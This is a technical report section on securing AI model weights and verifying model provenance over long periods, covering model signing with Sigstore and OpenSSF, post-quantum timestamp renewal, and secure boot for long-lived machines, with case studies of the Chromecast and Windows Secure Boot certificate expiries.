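Many developers and governments discuss protecting weights in terms of the five security levels in RAND's 2024 report. For each level, RAND describes the attackers a company should be able to stop and suggests measures to stop them. RAND presents the levels as a guide rather than a formal standard.

| Level | Attackers | Main requirements for encryption and keys |
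|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption of at least 128 bits in storage and on untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | 256-bit encryption in storage, and a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few central copies, and separate devices for weights and keys |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state attackers | Confidential computing that resists physical attack, with the key generated and kept inside the chip |
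| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that cannot output the weights |

None of the levels requires post-quantum cryptography or specifies how long an algorithm must last. A company could encrypt its weights with AES-256, send the key under 2048-bit RSA and pass a check of the encrypted file alone. The attacks of 2025 also showed that ordinary server processors still don't provide the physical resistance SL4 requires. RAND had noted in 2024 that the GPU versions lacked this resistance.

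In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues turned the highest level into a draft standard meant to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. They would keep weights in isolated enclaves, each within a single building. Any transfer too large for the enclave's limited connection would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Attackers could not record these transfers from the network, and if staff deliver the AES key by hand, there is no public-key exchange to break later. A courier could still lose a disk, but whoever found it would have to break AES-256 to read it. They concede that these restrictions could make training one model across several distant sites impractical.

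The draft requires two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, on the other links between buildings. This protects against a programming error or a hidden weakness in one supplier's product. But if both devices use the same elliptic curve to agree on their keys, a single mathematical advance can break the encryption on both. The draft's cryptography controls require government-validated equipment, but not post-quantum algorithms or a minimum security lifetime. A buyer could make up for this in the purchase contract by requiring that the two devices base their key exchanges on different mathematics and that at least one use a hand-delivered key.

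## Signing models so that their origin can be checked years later

People who download a model need *model provenance*, which is verifiable information about who produced it, what they made it from, and whether anyone has altered it since. Some will need this information long after the release. A hospital might have to show in 2036 which model analyzed its scans in 2026, and by then the algorithm used to sign the model may no longer be secure.

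### How to sign a model

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, introduced a common format for model signatures. A model usually consists of several weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. The format covers all of them with one signature, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Signing and checking take four steps:

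1. The developer's program computes a fingerprint of every file, for example with SHA-256.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file next to its fingerprint. For a model of 40 files this takes a few kilobytes, even if the weights fill a terabyte.
3. It signs the manifest and stores the result in a separate signature file, so the model's own files stay unchanged.
4. After downloading the model, the user's program computes the fingerprints again, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

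The developer can sign a model with a plain key pair, a certificate from the company's own authority, or Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. With any of these, the user has to know in advance whose signature to expect, because an attacker who alters a model can sign the altered version under another name. Users of *model-signing 1.1.1*, OpenSSF's tool, therefore enter the expected signer's identity when they check a model, according to its documentation. They need to get that identity from somewhere other than the download page, which an attacker may control.

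OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature each time someone uploads the model to a hub, deploys it in an application or uses it to build another model.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key or account signed exactly these files. A published fingerprint alone can show that a file has not changed since somebody recorded the fingerprint, but not that it was the right file to begin with (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*).

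The signature does not show that the model is safe, accurate or lawfully trained. If someone slipped harmful examples into the training data, the developer would sign the resulting model in good faith and every signature check would succeed. An old version with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, so an attacker can offer it as the current one. *Minisign 2 is here* (Denis, 2026) describes a remedy from a widely used file-signing tool, in which the signer adds a date or version number that the signature also covers.

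A signature also does not show how the file reached the user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that a file signed through Sigstore and uploaded to two download sites has the same signature on both.

Some projects record more of a model's history. In *Atlas* (2025), programs sign a statement of the inputs and outputs of each stage, from preparing the data to training the weights. If those programs recorded the stages correctly, a user can trace the finished model back to its datasets. An outside testing laboratory could also sign its safety results together with the model's overall fingerprint, which would tie the results to that exact model.

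### Who signs models today

The clearest public example of model signing is NVIDIA, which introduced it in its NGC catalogue in July 2025, according to Sigstore. The software collections Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central had adopted Sigstore for ordinary programs over the previous 14 months. People at Google, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Intel contributed to the OpenSSF effort, but their companies do not necessarily sign every model they release.

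A signature is also useless unless someone checks it. Sigstore has introduced a tool that automatically checks model signatures in Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software across groups of servers.

### Certificates that last ten minutes

Sigstore replaces a long-lived signing key, which a developer has to guard for years, with one that exists for a few minutes. The signer logs in through a service such as Google or GitHub, and the signing program creates a new key pair. Fulcio, Sigstore's certification authority, checks the login and issues a certificate linking the public key to the signer's identity, such as an email address. The program signs the manifest, sends the signature and certificate to a public log called Rekor, and discards the private key. The certificate expires after about ten minutes, as Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains.

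Discarding the key protects it from thieves but not from later forgery, because the certificate still contains the public key.

Almost everyone who checks a Sigstore signature does so after the certificate has expired. The signature is still good if they can establish that the signer made it during the certificate's ten-minute lifetime. Proof of the time can come from the log or from a *timestamp*, a signed statement that a particular fingerprint existed at a particular moment. Timestamps usually follow the internet standard RFC 3161. A timestamp authority receives only the fingerprint, so a developer can date an unreleased model without showing it to anyone.

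Verifiers have to handle this proof correctly. In November 2026 Chainguard, a software security company, found a flaw that let someone with one stolen login token keep signing new files indefinitely under an expired certificate. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the day they received the report. Anyone who checks archived models with older software needs to update it first.

### What has to survive

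A *transparency log* is a public list that its operator can extend but cannot secretly rewrite. Rekor, one such log, combines the fingerprints of its entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one fingerprint, the root, covers the whole list. Changing any old entry would change the root. Proving that an entry belongs to a list of a billion takes about 30 fingerprints, or 960 bytes.

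At regular intervals, the operator signs the latest root, producing a *checkpoint* (unrelated to the training checkpoints in the previous section). A dishonest operator could still show different lists to different people. Independent *witnesses* guard against this by checking that each new list only adds to the previous one before signing the checkpoint themselves, as Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* describes.

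Someone checking a signature ten years later needs several records:

| Record | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Manifest and signature file | Nobody can connect the model to its signer |
| Log entry, with the proof that the log contains it | Nothing independent confirms that the signer made the signature publicly |
| The log's roots and the keys for checking them | Nobody can tell the real log from an invented one |
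| Time record | The signature might date from after the certificate expired |
| List of trusted roots from the year of signing | The checker doesn't know which authorities and logs to accept |

A Sigstore signature file, called a bundle, normally includes the certificate and the log proof. Conner (2026), in *Quantum Proofing Sigstore*, puts the bundle's size at about 6.5 kilobytes, so it takes up negligible space when stored beside the weights. The list of trusted roots comes separately, through an update system that also replaces old keys. An archive should keep the list from the year of signing, in case a later one omits services that have closed.

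### A model signed in 2026 and checked in 2036

Suppose a developer signs a model in December 2026 using the elliptic curve P-256, Sigstore's default. In 2034 somebody learns to compute private keys on that curve, but SHA-256 stays secure. Two years later an auditor receives a copy of the model with a signature that verifies, and wants to know whether the copy is genuine.

| Evidence | Can the auditor rely on the signature? | What the answer depends on |
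|---|---|---|
| No timestamp | No | |
| Timestamp from 2026, also signed with P-256 | No | |
| Log entry from 2026, with roots that others saved | Yes | The hash function and a trustworthy copy of a root |
| Evidence renewed in 2030 with a post-quantum algorithm | Yes | The new algorithm and an honest timestamp authority |

A forger could have altered the model in 2035, computed the developer's private key and signed the altered version. Without a timestamp, the auditor cannot tell this signature from one made in 2026.

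The P-256 timestamp adds no protection, because the forger can also compute the timestamp authority's key and put any date on the forgery. It would help only if someone the auditor trusts had stored a copy before 2034.

The log entry is more useful because the auditor can check it against a root saved outside the log. Suppose that a university library saved the log's root on 31 December 2026. The auditor combines the entry with the 30 fingerprints in its proof and obtains the same root. If the log and its witnesses all signed with elliptic curves, the forger can imitate every signature, but would have to break the hash function to fit a false entry under the saved root. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives the same two conditions for a log of this kind: the hash function must resist collisions, and somebody must preserve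 the roots outside the log.

Witnesses help most in the long run if they keep the roots they have checked, because a witness that signs each root and then deletes it leaves only a signature, which anyone can forge after 2034.

The renewed evidence works without a library. In 2030 the developer sends a fingerprint of the old signature, certificate and timestamp to an authority, which issues a new timestamp signed with a post-quantum algorithm. In 2036 the auditor can check the new timestamp and conclude that the signature already existed in 2030, four years before P-256 failed, when only the developer could have made it.

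### Renewing the evidence in time

RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, defines an *evidence record*, a chain of timestamps in which each new one covers those before it. Before a signature algorithm becomes unreliable, the archive only needs to add a new timestamp over the existing chain, but before the hash function does, it has to reread the original files and compute new fingerprints. At one gigabyte per second, reading a terabyte of weights takes about 17 minutes. An archive can also combine its models' fingerprints as a log does, so that one timestamp renews the evidence for thousands of models.

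Renewal has to happen before anyone breaks the algorithm, and the first break may be secret. Someone who secretly broke P-256 in 2028 could forge a signature and a timestamp dated 2026, then have them renewed in 2030 alongside genuine ones. A timestamp authority confirms only that it received a fingerprint, not that the evidence behind it is true. The earlier estimates put the early date for 256-bit curves at "now", so developers who have signed models with these curves should get a post-quantum timestamp immediately rather than in 2030.

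Hayden-IO, a Sigstore maintainer, proposed in *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm* that Rekor sign each checkpoint with ML-DSA as well as an elliptic-curve algorithm. Because a checkpoint covers every entry in the log, one new signature would protect the record of all the old ones, even if the developers who made them did nothing. After an attack became known, verifiers could choose a position in the log, keep trusting older types of signature before it, and require post-quantum signatures after it.

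A company that still has its files can instead sign them again. *Determinate Systems is moving to post-quantum cryptography* (Christensen, 2026) describes a software supplier's plan to add ML-DSA signatures to the packages it already distributes and send customers the new public key in an ordinary update. The method is simple, but it shows only that the company vouches for the files when it re-signs them, not who signed them originally. It also can't be used once the company has closed, whereas an archive can renew timestamps without the original signer's help.

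### Choosing a signature algorithm

Post-quantum signatures are much larger than the ones they replace. SLH-DSA has versions with smaller signatures, marked "s", and versions with faster signing, marked "f".

| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with P-256 | 65 | 70–72 |
| RSA, 2048 bits | About 260 | 256 |
| RSA, 3072 bits | About 390 | 384 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
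| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 |
| SLH-DSA-256f | 64 | 49,856 |

The difference in signature size hardly matters for a model, because the developer signs the manifest once, however many files it lists. Even the largest signature in the table would add only one part in 20 million to a one-terabyte model, and 1% to a five-megabyte model that detects a wake word.

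Post-quantum signatures mainly burden the log, because it has to store everyone's signatures. Conner calculates that 2,500 ECDSA signatures take up 180 kilobytes, while the same number of ML-DSA-65 signatures take up 8.25 megabytes. Hayden-IO therefore proposed that the public log include post-quantum signatures only on checkpoints, not on individual entries.

ML-DSA is the obvious choice for signatures that users will check in the next few years. Cloudflare's *ML-DSA will have to do* rates it the best all-round post-quantum signature among current standards, despite its size. Sigstore's maintainers lean towards ML-DSA-44, the smallest version. In a change to the project's list of algorithms, Hayden-IO (2026) reported that cryptographers generally considered ML-DSA-44 sufficient and expected the larger versions to serve mainly special cases such as government requirements. Hayden-IO also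 told developers not to use LMS, because no Sigstore software will support it.

Denis chose SLH-DSA for Minisign 2, which he released on 4 December 2026. He wanted signatures to stay valid long term and worried that AI might find an unexpected weakness in newer schemes. He also valued its simple code and its 32-byte public keys, which people can copy and paste. SLH-DSA is slow, but he considers the delay negligible for software updates. He would have preferred FAEST, a more compact scheme that also avoids lattices, but NIST has not standardised it and may still accept changes until August 2027.

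Denis's choice is safer for evidence that may sit in an archive for decades. Because of doubts about structured lattices, the earlier estimates gave ML-DSA an early date of 2035, a year before the auditor in the example checks the model. The early date for hash-based signatures was after 2050. A developer whose users can check only ML-DSA can attach both signatures. Everyday software can then use ML-DSA, but a later auditor must insist on the hash-based SLH-DSA signature.

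### What the tools support

Sigstore has been cautious about adopting post-quantum keys for its public services. It planned to let signers experiment with the keys first, then convert the services once Go, the programming language they use, had a reliable implementation (Sigstore, 2025). In early 2026 its community proposed a timetable, but the detailed design was not yet available (Sigstore, 2026).

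Organisations that run their own copy of Sigstore have more freedom over which algorithms they use. P-256 used to be hard-coded in most of Sigstore. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes two years of work to replace it with a list of approved combinations of signature and hash algorithms that each operator can choose from. Trail of Bits also wrote working versions of ML-DSA and LMS to test the design.

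In May 2026 Conner, who works at the software company Red Hat, demonstrated three ways to make Sigstore itself resistant to quantum attacks:

| Design | Bundle size | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore as it is | 6.5 KB | A quantum attacker could forge everything |
| ML-DSA signatures on the log | 16.9 KB | Forged certificates remain possible, though the log would expose them |
| An ML-DSA signature on every certificate | 43.6 KB | Certificates become ten times larger |
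| One ML-DSA signature for a whole batch of certificates | 15.1 KB | Signers wait for a batch, and existing software cannot read the certificates |

Conner combines either certificate design with the protected log, but the signature on the model stays vulnerable unless the signer also uses a post-quantum key. Blauzvern's *Simplicity through Transparency* presents a later design that would centre the whole system on the log, so that users would only have to check a signed checkpoint.

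Transparency.dev reports that several logs built with its software now have ML-DSA signatures on their checkpoints, with matching signatures from Google's test witnesses. Sigstore also relies on login tokens issued by Google and GitHub, which had no standard post-quantum signature. *Post-Quantum Signatures for JOSE and COSE* (Musings on Digital Identity, 2026) announced RFC 9964, which defines how to use ML-DSA in those formats, but the login services still have to adopt it.

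OpenSSF's model-signing format allows different kinds of keys, but the versions of its tool released in 2025 accepted only elliptic-curve keys from developers who supplied their own. The signature is stored in an ordinary file, so a developer can work around this limit by signing that file with a separate post-quantum tool such as Minisign 2. The new signature covers the manifest and, through it, every file in the model.

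Companies often keep signing keys in *hardware security modules*, tamper-resistant devices that sign on request and never release the key. Two large makers, Thales and Entrust, added ML-DSA through firmware updates in 2025. Google's key management service started a preview of ML-DSA and SLH-DSA in February of that year, and Amazon's began offering ML-DSA signatures in June. A buyer that needs government-validated equipment should ask whether the validation covers the firmware version with the new algorithms.

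### How the evidence fails

A log can disappear when its operator runs out of money or starts a new log and stops serving the old one. The signer's own bundle still contains the proof, but the auditor also needs a root from a source that the signer doesn't control. Sigstore publishes a searchable copy of Rekor's contents, so libraries and other archives can easily keep their own copies. Preserving just the roots would take only a few dozen bytes a day.

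Renewal is more likely to fail through neglect. The employee who signed the model leaves, another company buys the developer, and nobody is responsible for getting the new timestamp due in 2030. Once the old algorithm breaks, it is too late to get one, and the signature can be trusted only if someone saved a log root. A developer should make a specific person responsible for renewal and give copies of the evidence to an outside archive. If the developer's internet domain lapses, a stranger can also register it and obtain valid certificates for the developer's old email address.

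Verifiers may accept the old P-256 algorithm for too long. Removing it altogether would make them reject genuine models from 2026, but accepting it unconditionally would let forgeries through. The sensible rule is to accept a P-256 signature only with independent evidence that it existed before a cut-off date. The verifier's settings must enforce this rule, because an attacker can change anything in the file. Trail of Bits describes how some web software let login tokens specify their own algorithm. Attackers wrote "none", and the software accepted tokens with no signature. Old trusted keys are just as dangerous, because, as Valsorda warns, authentication becomes secure only after the last vulnerable key is gone.

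A log can expose a forged signature only if somebody looks for it. *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to watch the log for signatures under their own identity that they did not make.

### Credentials on AI-generated media

Images and videos from AI generators often carry a related signature. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, defines *Content Credentials*, a signed record of how a file was made and edited. An image generator can attach one to mark an image as AI-generated. As with a model, a fingerprint connects the record to the content, and an RFC 3161 timestamp can keep the signature valid after the certificate expires. The signature does not show that the scene in an image is real or that its caption is true.

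Content Credentials are harder to preserve than model signatures. They are usually stored inside the file, and many websites remove them when resizing an upload, so a missing credential is weak evidence about where an image came from. Image files are also much smaller than model files, so a 4.6-kilobyte ML-DSA signature adds about 2% to a 200-kilobyte picture. A developer may have only a few dozen models to maintain, but there are billions of pictures, too many to renew their timestamps one at a time.

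C2PA's 2025 specification allowed only RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. Its signature format is based on COSE, one of the two formats that RFC 9964 extends to ML-DSA, so the coalition now has a standard way to add post-quantum signatures. Adding them would not protect pictures that are already signed. A newspaper that wants to prove in 2036 that it published a photograph in 2026 should itself keep the original file with its credential and renew the evidence, as an archive of AI models would.

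## Keeping AI in vehicles, medical devices and machines secure over a long service life

An archive can renew the evidence around an old signature, but this doesn't work for a machine that checks signatures with a key fixed in its chip. The problem becomes more serious the longer the machine runs, and machines often run longer than their makers planned.

### How long machines run and how long makers support them

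The average light vehicle on American roads was 12.8 years old in 2025, according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025). Average service life is longer, because those vehicles are still in use. Owners scrap about 4.5% of the 289 million vehicles each year, which implies an average service life of roughly 22 years. Europe's 255 million cars are 12.5 years old on average, according to L'Observatoire Cetelem's *Europe's car fleet*, which uses figures from the carmakers' association ACEA. ACEA's *Vehicles on European roads 2026* (2026) notes that replacing older vehicles with newer models can take decades.

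The FBI warned in 2022 that medical device hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years. NIST's guide to industrial control systems lists a lifetime of 10 to 15 years for their components, compared with three to five for office computers. Large communications satellites usually have a design life of about 15 years, while SpaceX plans on about five for its Starlink satellites. Some machines last far longer than planned. Landsat 5, which NASA launched in 1984 for a three-year mission, stayed in service until 2013.

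The computing modules that run AI models inside these machines have shorter lives. NVIDIA's Jetson modules are common in robots, and the company plans to supply the Orin generation until 2032, ten years before the factory robot retires. Software support can end even before supply does. NVIDIA ended support for JetPack 4, the system software for its older Jetson Nano, in November 2024, although it planned to keep selling the module until January 2027.

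The law sets few firm periods.

| Rule | What it covers | Support it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected products sold from 11 December 2027, but not cars or medical devices | Security updates for the expected time of use, and for at least five years unless the product will be in use for less |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | New road vehicles in the EU and other countries that apply them | A process for managing security risks until the last vehicle of the type leaves service, and protected updates |
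| EU Medical Device Regulation | Medical devices | Safety and performance over the lifetime that the maker states |
| Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | New medical devices that can connect to the internet | A plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, with regular updates |

A robot sold in the summer of 2027 would not be subject to the Cyber Resilience Act's support requirement, although its maker would still have to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. If the robot were sold a year later, its maker would have to justify any support period much shorter than its expected 15-year life. The vehicle rules come closest to covering the whole service life, but they don't specify how many years a maker must issue updates. None of the four rules requires a signature algorithm that will stay secure for as long as the machine is in use.

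### From the chip to the model

*Secure boot* is a chain of checks that a device carries out every time it starts, so that it runs only software its maker has signed. In the factory robot it works like this:

1. The processor runs a short program in its *boot ROM*, memory whose contents the chip factory fixed for good.
2. The ROM program reads the maker's public key from ordinary flash memory and computes its fingerprint. It compares this with a 32-byte fingerprint in the chip's *fuses*, tiny links that the maker can burn only once.
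3. If the two match, the ROM program uses the key to check the signature on the boot program, and then starts it.
4. The boot program checks the operating system with a key of its own.
5. The operating system checks the control software and the vision model before loading them.

The robot downloads each update into a spare area of memory, then checks the signature and uses the version number to reject old releases. If the new version fails to start, the robot returns to the previous one.

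| Link | Where it is | Can the maker change it after sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | In the processor's silicon | No |
| Fingerprint of the root key | Fuses | Only by burning spare fuses, if the design has any |
| Boot program | Flash memory | Yes, with a signature that the ROM accepts |
| Operating system | Flash memory | Yes, with a signature that the boot program accepts |
| Vision model | Flash memory or disk | Yes, with a signature that the operating system accepts |

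Chipmakers make the ROM unchangeable on purpose, since anyone who could rewrite it could also remove the signature check. If the ROM contains only code for checking RSA signatures, it cannot check an ML-DSA signature, whatever the fuses hold. The fuses themselves rarely prevent a change of algorithm, because a 32-byte fingerprint can represent a public key of any size, including the 1,952-byte key of ML-DSA-65.

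### What a forger could install

Someone who can forge the signature on the boot program controls everything that starts after it. They could install an operating system that skips the remaining checks, and a vision model that works normally except that it fails to recognise a person in certain clothes. They could read the maker's model once the robot has decrypted it. They could also replace the keys for later updates, so that the robot rejects the maker's fix while still reporting the correct version number.

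An attacker who has forged software still has to get it onto the robot. If the update program relies on the same broken algorithm, an attacker who can pose as the update server may be able to install it over the network, and the same forged file works on every robot with that root key. Otherwise, the attacker needs physical access or a separate flaw.

An attacker who can forge only the model's signature can do less damage. They could change what the robot sees, but the maker could still send a new operating system that trusts a different key.

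Safety equipment that doesn't depend on the main processor limits the harm in either case. A light barrier wired directly to the power supply will stop the arm whatever the vision model outputs. Some chips also compute a fingerprint of the boot program before running it and include it in their attestations, so a remote server can detect a program the maker never issued. This works only if the attestation's signature is still secure and somebody checks the attestation.

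There are no reports of anyone forging a boot signature with a quantum computer. But certificates that expired while devices were still in use have already caused widespread problems, and the repairs show how hard it is to renew certificates on machines already in homes and offices.

### Chromecast, March 2025

Chromecasts are small devices that play video or music from a phone on a television or loudspeaker. Each one holds a certificate that Google's apps check to confirm that the device is genuine. *Chromecast chaos* (Cluley, 2025) reports that another certificate, which the device's own certificate depends on, expired on 9 March 2025 after ten years. The apps then marked the second-generation Chromecast and the Chromecast Audio as untrusted and stopped working with them.

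Nothing in the devices had broken. Slashdot's *As Chromecast Outage Drags On, Fix Could Be Days To Weeks Away*, quoting The Register, reports that unofficial apps such as VLC still worked. Google did not say how many devices were affected. It had sold more than 100 million Chromecasts of all generations by 2024, so the number was below that but may well have been in the millions.

Tom Hebb, a software engineer who had studied the devices, told The Register that Google could not solve the problem on its servers. He said Google could either change its apps to accept the expired certificate, which he expected to be quicker, or build an update for the devices, which would take over a month. Earlier Chromecasts had certificates valid for 20 years, which The Register took as a sign that the shorter period was a mistake rather than a plan to make people buy new devices.

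Google was faster than Hebb expected. It announced on 11 March that it had found the cause, began sending out new firmware on the 13th and declared the disruption over on the 17th (Google, 2025). *Borked Chromecasts are beginning to receive their update* (Cluley, 2025) describes how the update moved the devices to a new certification authority. *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there's a catch* (CyberInsider, 2025) reports that one user who examined the update found a certificate valid until 2045 and the same device key as before. Keeping the key made the repair simpler because Google did not have to deliver a new secret to each device.

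Owners who had reset their Chromecasts to factory settings had to wait longer. A reset erases the Wi-Fi password, and the owner needs Google's app to enter it again. The app could not set up a device with an expired certificate, so the device could not go online to download a new certificate. Google told people not to reset their Chromecasts, but angry owners replied that they had followed instructions on its own help pages. Google also had to update its phone apps, and the updates reached everyone on 20 March.

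A Chromecast that was switched off could not receive the repair until someone plugged it in. One owner wrote on Slashdot that a device updated itself immediately when switched on after several weeks. No one had promised such a repair, since Google guarantees security updates for only five years from launch. That period ended for both products in September 2020, though Google has continued to list them as receiving critical fixes. Hebb warned that certificates in the Chromecast Ultra and Google Home would expire in March 2026, and those in the Google Home Mini in January 2027.

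### Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates, 2026

Windows PCs have their own version of secure boot, called Secure Boot, which relied on certificates Microsoft issued in 2011. Replacing them affected more than one billion devices, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Many industrial controllers and medical workstations also run Windows, so the replacement concerned more than office computers.

The certificates form a hierarchy (Microsoft, 2025). The PC's manufacturer usually owns the *platform key* at the top. Below it, *key enrollment keys* authorise changes to two lists, one of trusted signers and one of software that the PC must refuse to start.

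| 2011 certificate | Purpose | Expired in 2026 on |
|---|---|---|
| KEK CA | Signs changes to the two lists | 24 June |
| UEFI CA | Signs startup software from other companies | 27 June |
| Windows Production PCA | Signs the program that starts Windows | 19 October |

Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that, unlike the Chromecasts, a PC without the new certificates still starts and installs ordinary Windows updates. PC firmware generally ignores a certificate's end date when it checks a signature, which is sensible because the PC's clock may be wrong. But Microsoft signs new startup software under certificates from 2023, which the old PC does not trust, so the PC can no longer receive fixes for flaws in its startup software or block newly discovered malicious programs.

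Microsoft needed other companies' help to install the new certificates. PC makers had built them into almost all devices shipped in 2025 and many shipped in 2024, according to Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026). Microsoft delivered them to older PCs through monthly Windows updates, starting in January 2026 with models on which it was confident the change would work, according to its rollout log (Microsoft, 2026). Some older PCs first needed new firmware from their makers.

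Microsoft's *Keeping the enterprise secure by default* (2026) gives the most detailed figures, which cover the company's own fleet of about 500,000 devices. A pilot on 35,000 of them succeeded on 95%, leaving about 1,750 that needed more work. The company started the full rollout in February 2026 and reached 86% of devices after 70 days, but only 97% by August. Much of the remaining work involved unusual equipment such as meeting-room systems and virtual machines.

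The last 3% of that fleet is 15,000 devices, and the same share of a billion would be 30 million. Most organisations also have less control over their PCs than Microsoft has over its own. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* warns that even a PC that Microsoft manages can miss the change if a company firewall blocks the diagnostic data Microsoft relies on.

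Maldonado (2026) reported in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* that all the 2011 Secure Boot certificates had expired by late October, and that PCs without replacements were still starting. Some of those PCs will never get the new certificates because they run unsupported versions of Windows. Microsoft (2026) lists others whose firmware cannot accept the change or whose maker has stopped supporting the model. It advises owners of such PCs to leave Secure Boot on, because it still blocks the threats it already recognises.

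The new certificates still use RSA. By the earlier estimates, 2048-bit RSA could be broken as early as 2030, so the industry will have to replace the certificates again, this time with ones that use post-quantum signatures, possibly within a few years. A PC whose firmware cannot verify those signatures will need a firmware update before it can use the replacements.

### Keeping the update channel open

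Both repairs depended on a way of reaching the devices that did not need the expired certificate. Repair will be harder for some Windows PCs in 2027, because the certificates that PCs use to recognise the Windows Update servers expire on 17 May and 19 June, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027*. Supported PCs with recent updates already have the replacements. Supported PCs that still lack them when the old certificates expire will lose the connection until someone installs the missing update by hand or through the company's own management tools. Unsupported PCs will lose Windows Update altogether.

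Windows 10 Enterprise 2019 LTSC, a long-support edition meant for equipment that rarely changes, is one of the versions with the May deadline. Suppose a hospital uses it to run a scanner's AI software and avoids updates because each one requires new tests. The hospital has to install the July 2026 update or a later one before 17 May, or the scanner's computer will stop receiving updates directly from Microsoft.

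A machine with an AI model needs its update channel for longer than one with fixed software. A factory will change the parts its robots handle, cities will change road layouts, and a hospital's new scanner may produce images unlike those in the training data. The model may therefore need retraining even in the machine's last year of service. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices get planned model changes approved in advance, which removes one reason to delay updates but doesn't keep the update channel working.

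The channel includes the update server, its domain name, the signing keys and the people authorized to use those keys. The maker also has to keep the tools that convert new models to run on the old processor. In 2041 the robot's chip will be 14 years old, and AI software current at that time may no longer support it. Archiving a copy of the tools and testing it every year costs little compared with rebuilding them.

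The old and new certificates need to overlap for as long as any device might be offline. If a spare robot can sit in a warehouse for three years, the maker should start distributing a replacement certificate more than three years before the old one expires. The machines should also be able to install a signed update locally, without the server. Buyers can ask for a contract that passes the tools and signing authority to another company if the maker closes, though this gives one more organisation the power to sign software for the machines.

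### Choosing signatures for a new machine

The earlier estimates favoured hash-based signatures for a key that has to last until 2042. Secure boot researchers often choose them too. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026), for example, prefers them because boot signatures must stay reliable for a long time, which requires a mature and highly secure algorithm.

LMS gives the smallest of these signatures, but the maker must decide at the start how many one-time keys to create. Twelve releases a year for 20 years, each for four hardware versions, would use 960 keys. A stock of 1,024 would leave only 64 for test builds and emergency fixes. A stock of 32,768 adds just 120 bytes to each signature, so the maker has little reason to choose the smaller one.

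Ordinary backups make it easy to reuse one of these keys by mistake. If a signing computer fails after its 300th signature and staff restore a copy made after the 250th, the restored computer will use 50 keys again. NIST therefore requires the private key to stay inside a hardware module that does not export it. To keep signing if a module is lost, the maker can create separate stocks of keys in two modules at different sites and have the machines trust both public keys.

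SLH-DSA and ML-DSA have longer signatures but no one-time keys to keep track of.

The times below are for a small processor, the Cortex-M4, running at 100 million cycles per second. The ML-DSA and SLH-DSA times come from rounded cycle counts in pqm4, which *Zirah* (2026) describes as a library and benchmark suite for that processor. The LMS times are estimates based on the number of hash computations, at about 3,000 cycles each.

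| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS, compact settings | 48 | 1,020 | About 100 ms |
| LMS, fast settings | 48 | 1,620 | About 12 ms |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | About 70 ms |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | About 25 ms |

Both LMS versions use 24-byte hashes and 32,768 keys. The compact version needs about 3,300 hash computations to check a signature, and the fast version about 400. The fast version's signatures are 600 bytes longer, but checking each one takes nearly a tenth of a second less. A processor with a hardware hash unit would check either version faster.

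None of these delays would matter much in a robot, where computing the fingerprint of the software takes longer. Fingerprinting a two-gigabyte vision model at 500 megabytes per second takes four seconds, whichever signature the maker chooses. A designer who needs a faster start can divide the model into blocks, sign one fingerprint that covers all of them, and check each block as the machine loads it.

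Working memory can be a tighter limit than time. Common ML-DSA programs for the Cortex-M4 need 50 to 100 kilobytes, more than many small chips can spare during startup. In 2022 Joppe Bos and colleagues at the chipmaker NXP reduced the memory needed to check a signature to under three kilobytes, though the check ran more slowly. *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026) examines how much signing time varies on a still smaller processor, since an ML-DSA signer sometimes has to discard a result and try again. This variation does not slow a machine's startup, which only involves checking signatures.

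Small choices in the signature format also become permanent. ML-DSA can sign either the message itself or a hash of it, and it accepts an optional label called a context. *Zirah* points out that the signer and verifier must make the same choices. A maker that settles them after sending the ROM to the chip factory may find that the chip rejects signatures from its signing equipment.

The ROM can also require a hybrid of two signatures, for example LMS and ML-DSA. With the compact LMS settings, the pair takes up about 4.3 kilobytes and adds an eighth of a second to startup on the processor above. The greater drawback is that the ROM must hold more code, which nobody can correct. The maker must also keep both signing systems working, because losing either would end all updates to the boot program.

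Spare root keys let a device maker recover if the key in use is stolen. NXP's i.MX processors can accept up to four root keys, and the maker can cancel three of them by burning fuses. After a theft, the maker cancels the stolen key and signs with the next one. The spares should be stored apart from the active key so that a thief can't take them all at once. At least one should also use a different algorithm, because a mathematical attack could otherwise break all four. The ROM has to contain the code for that algorithm from the start.

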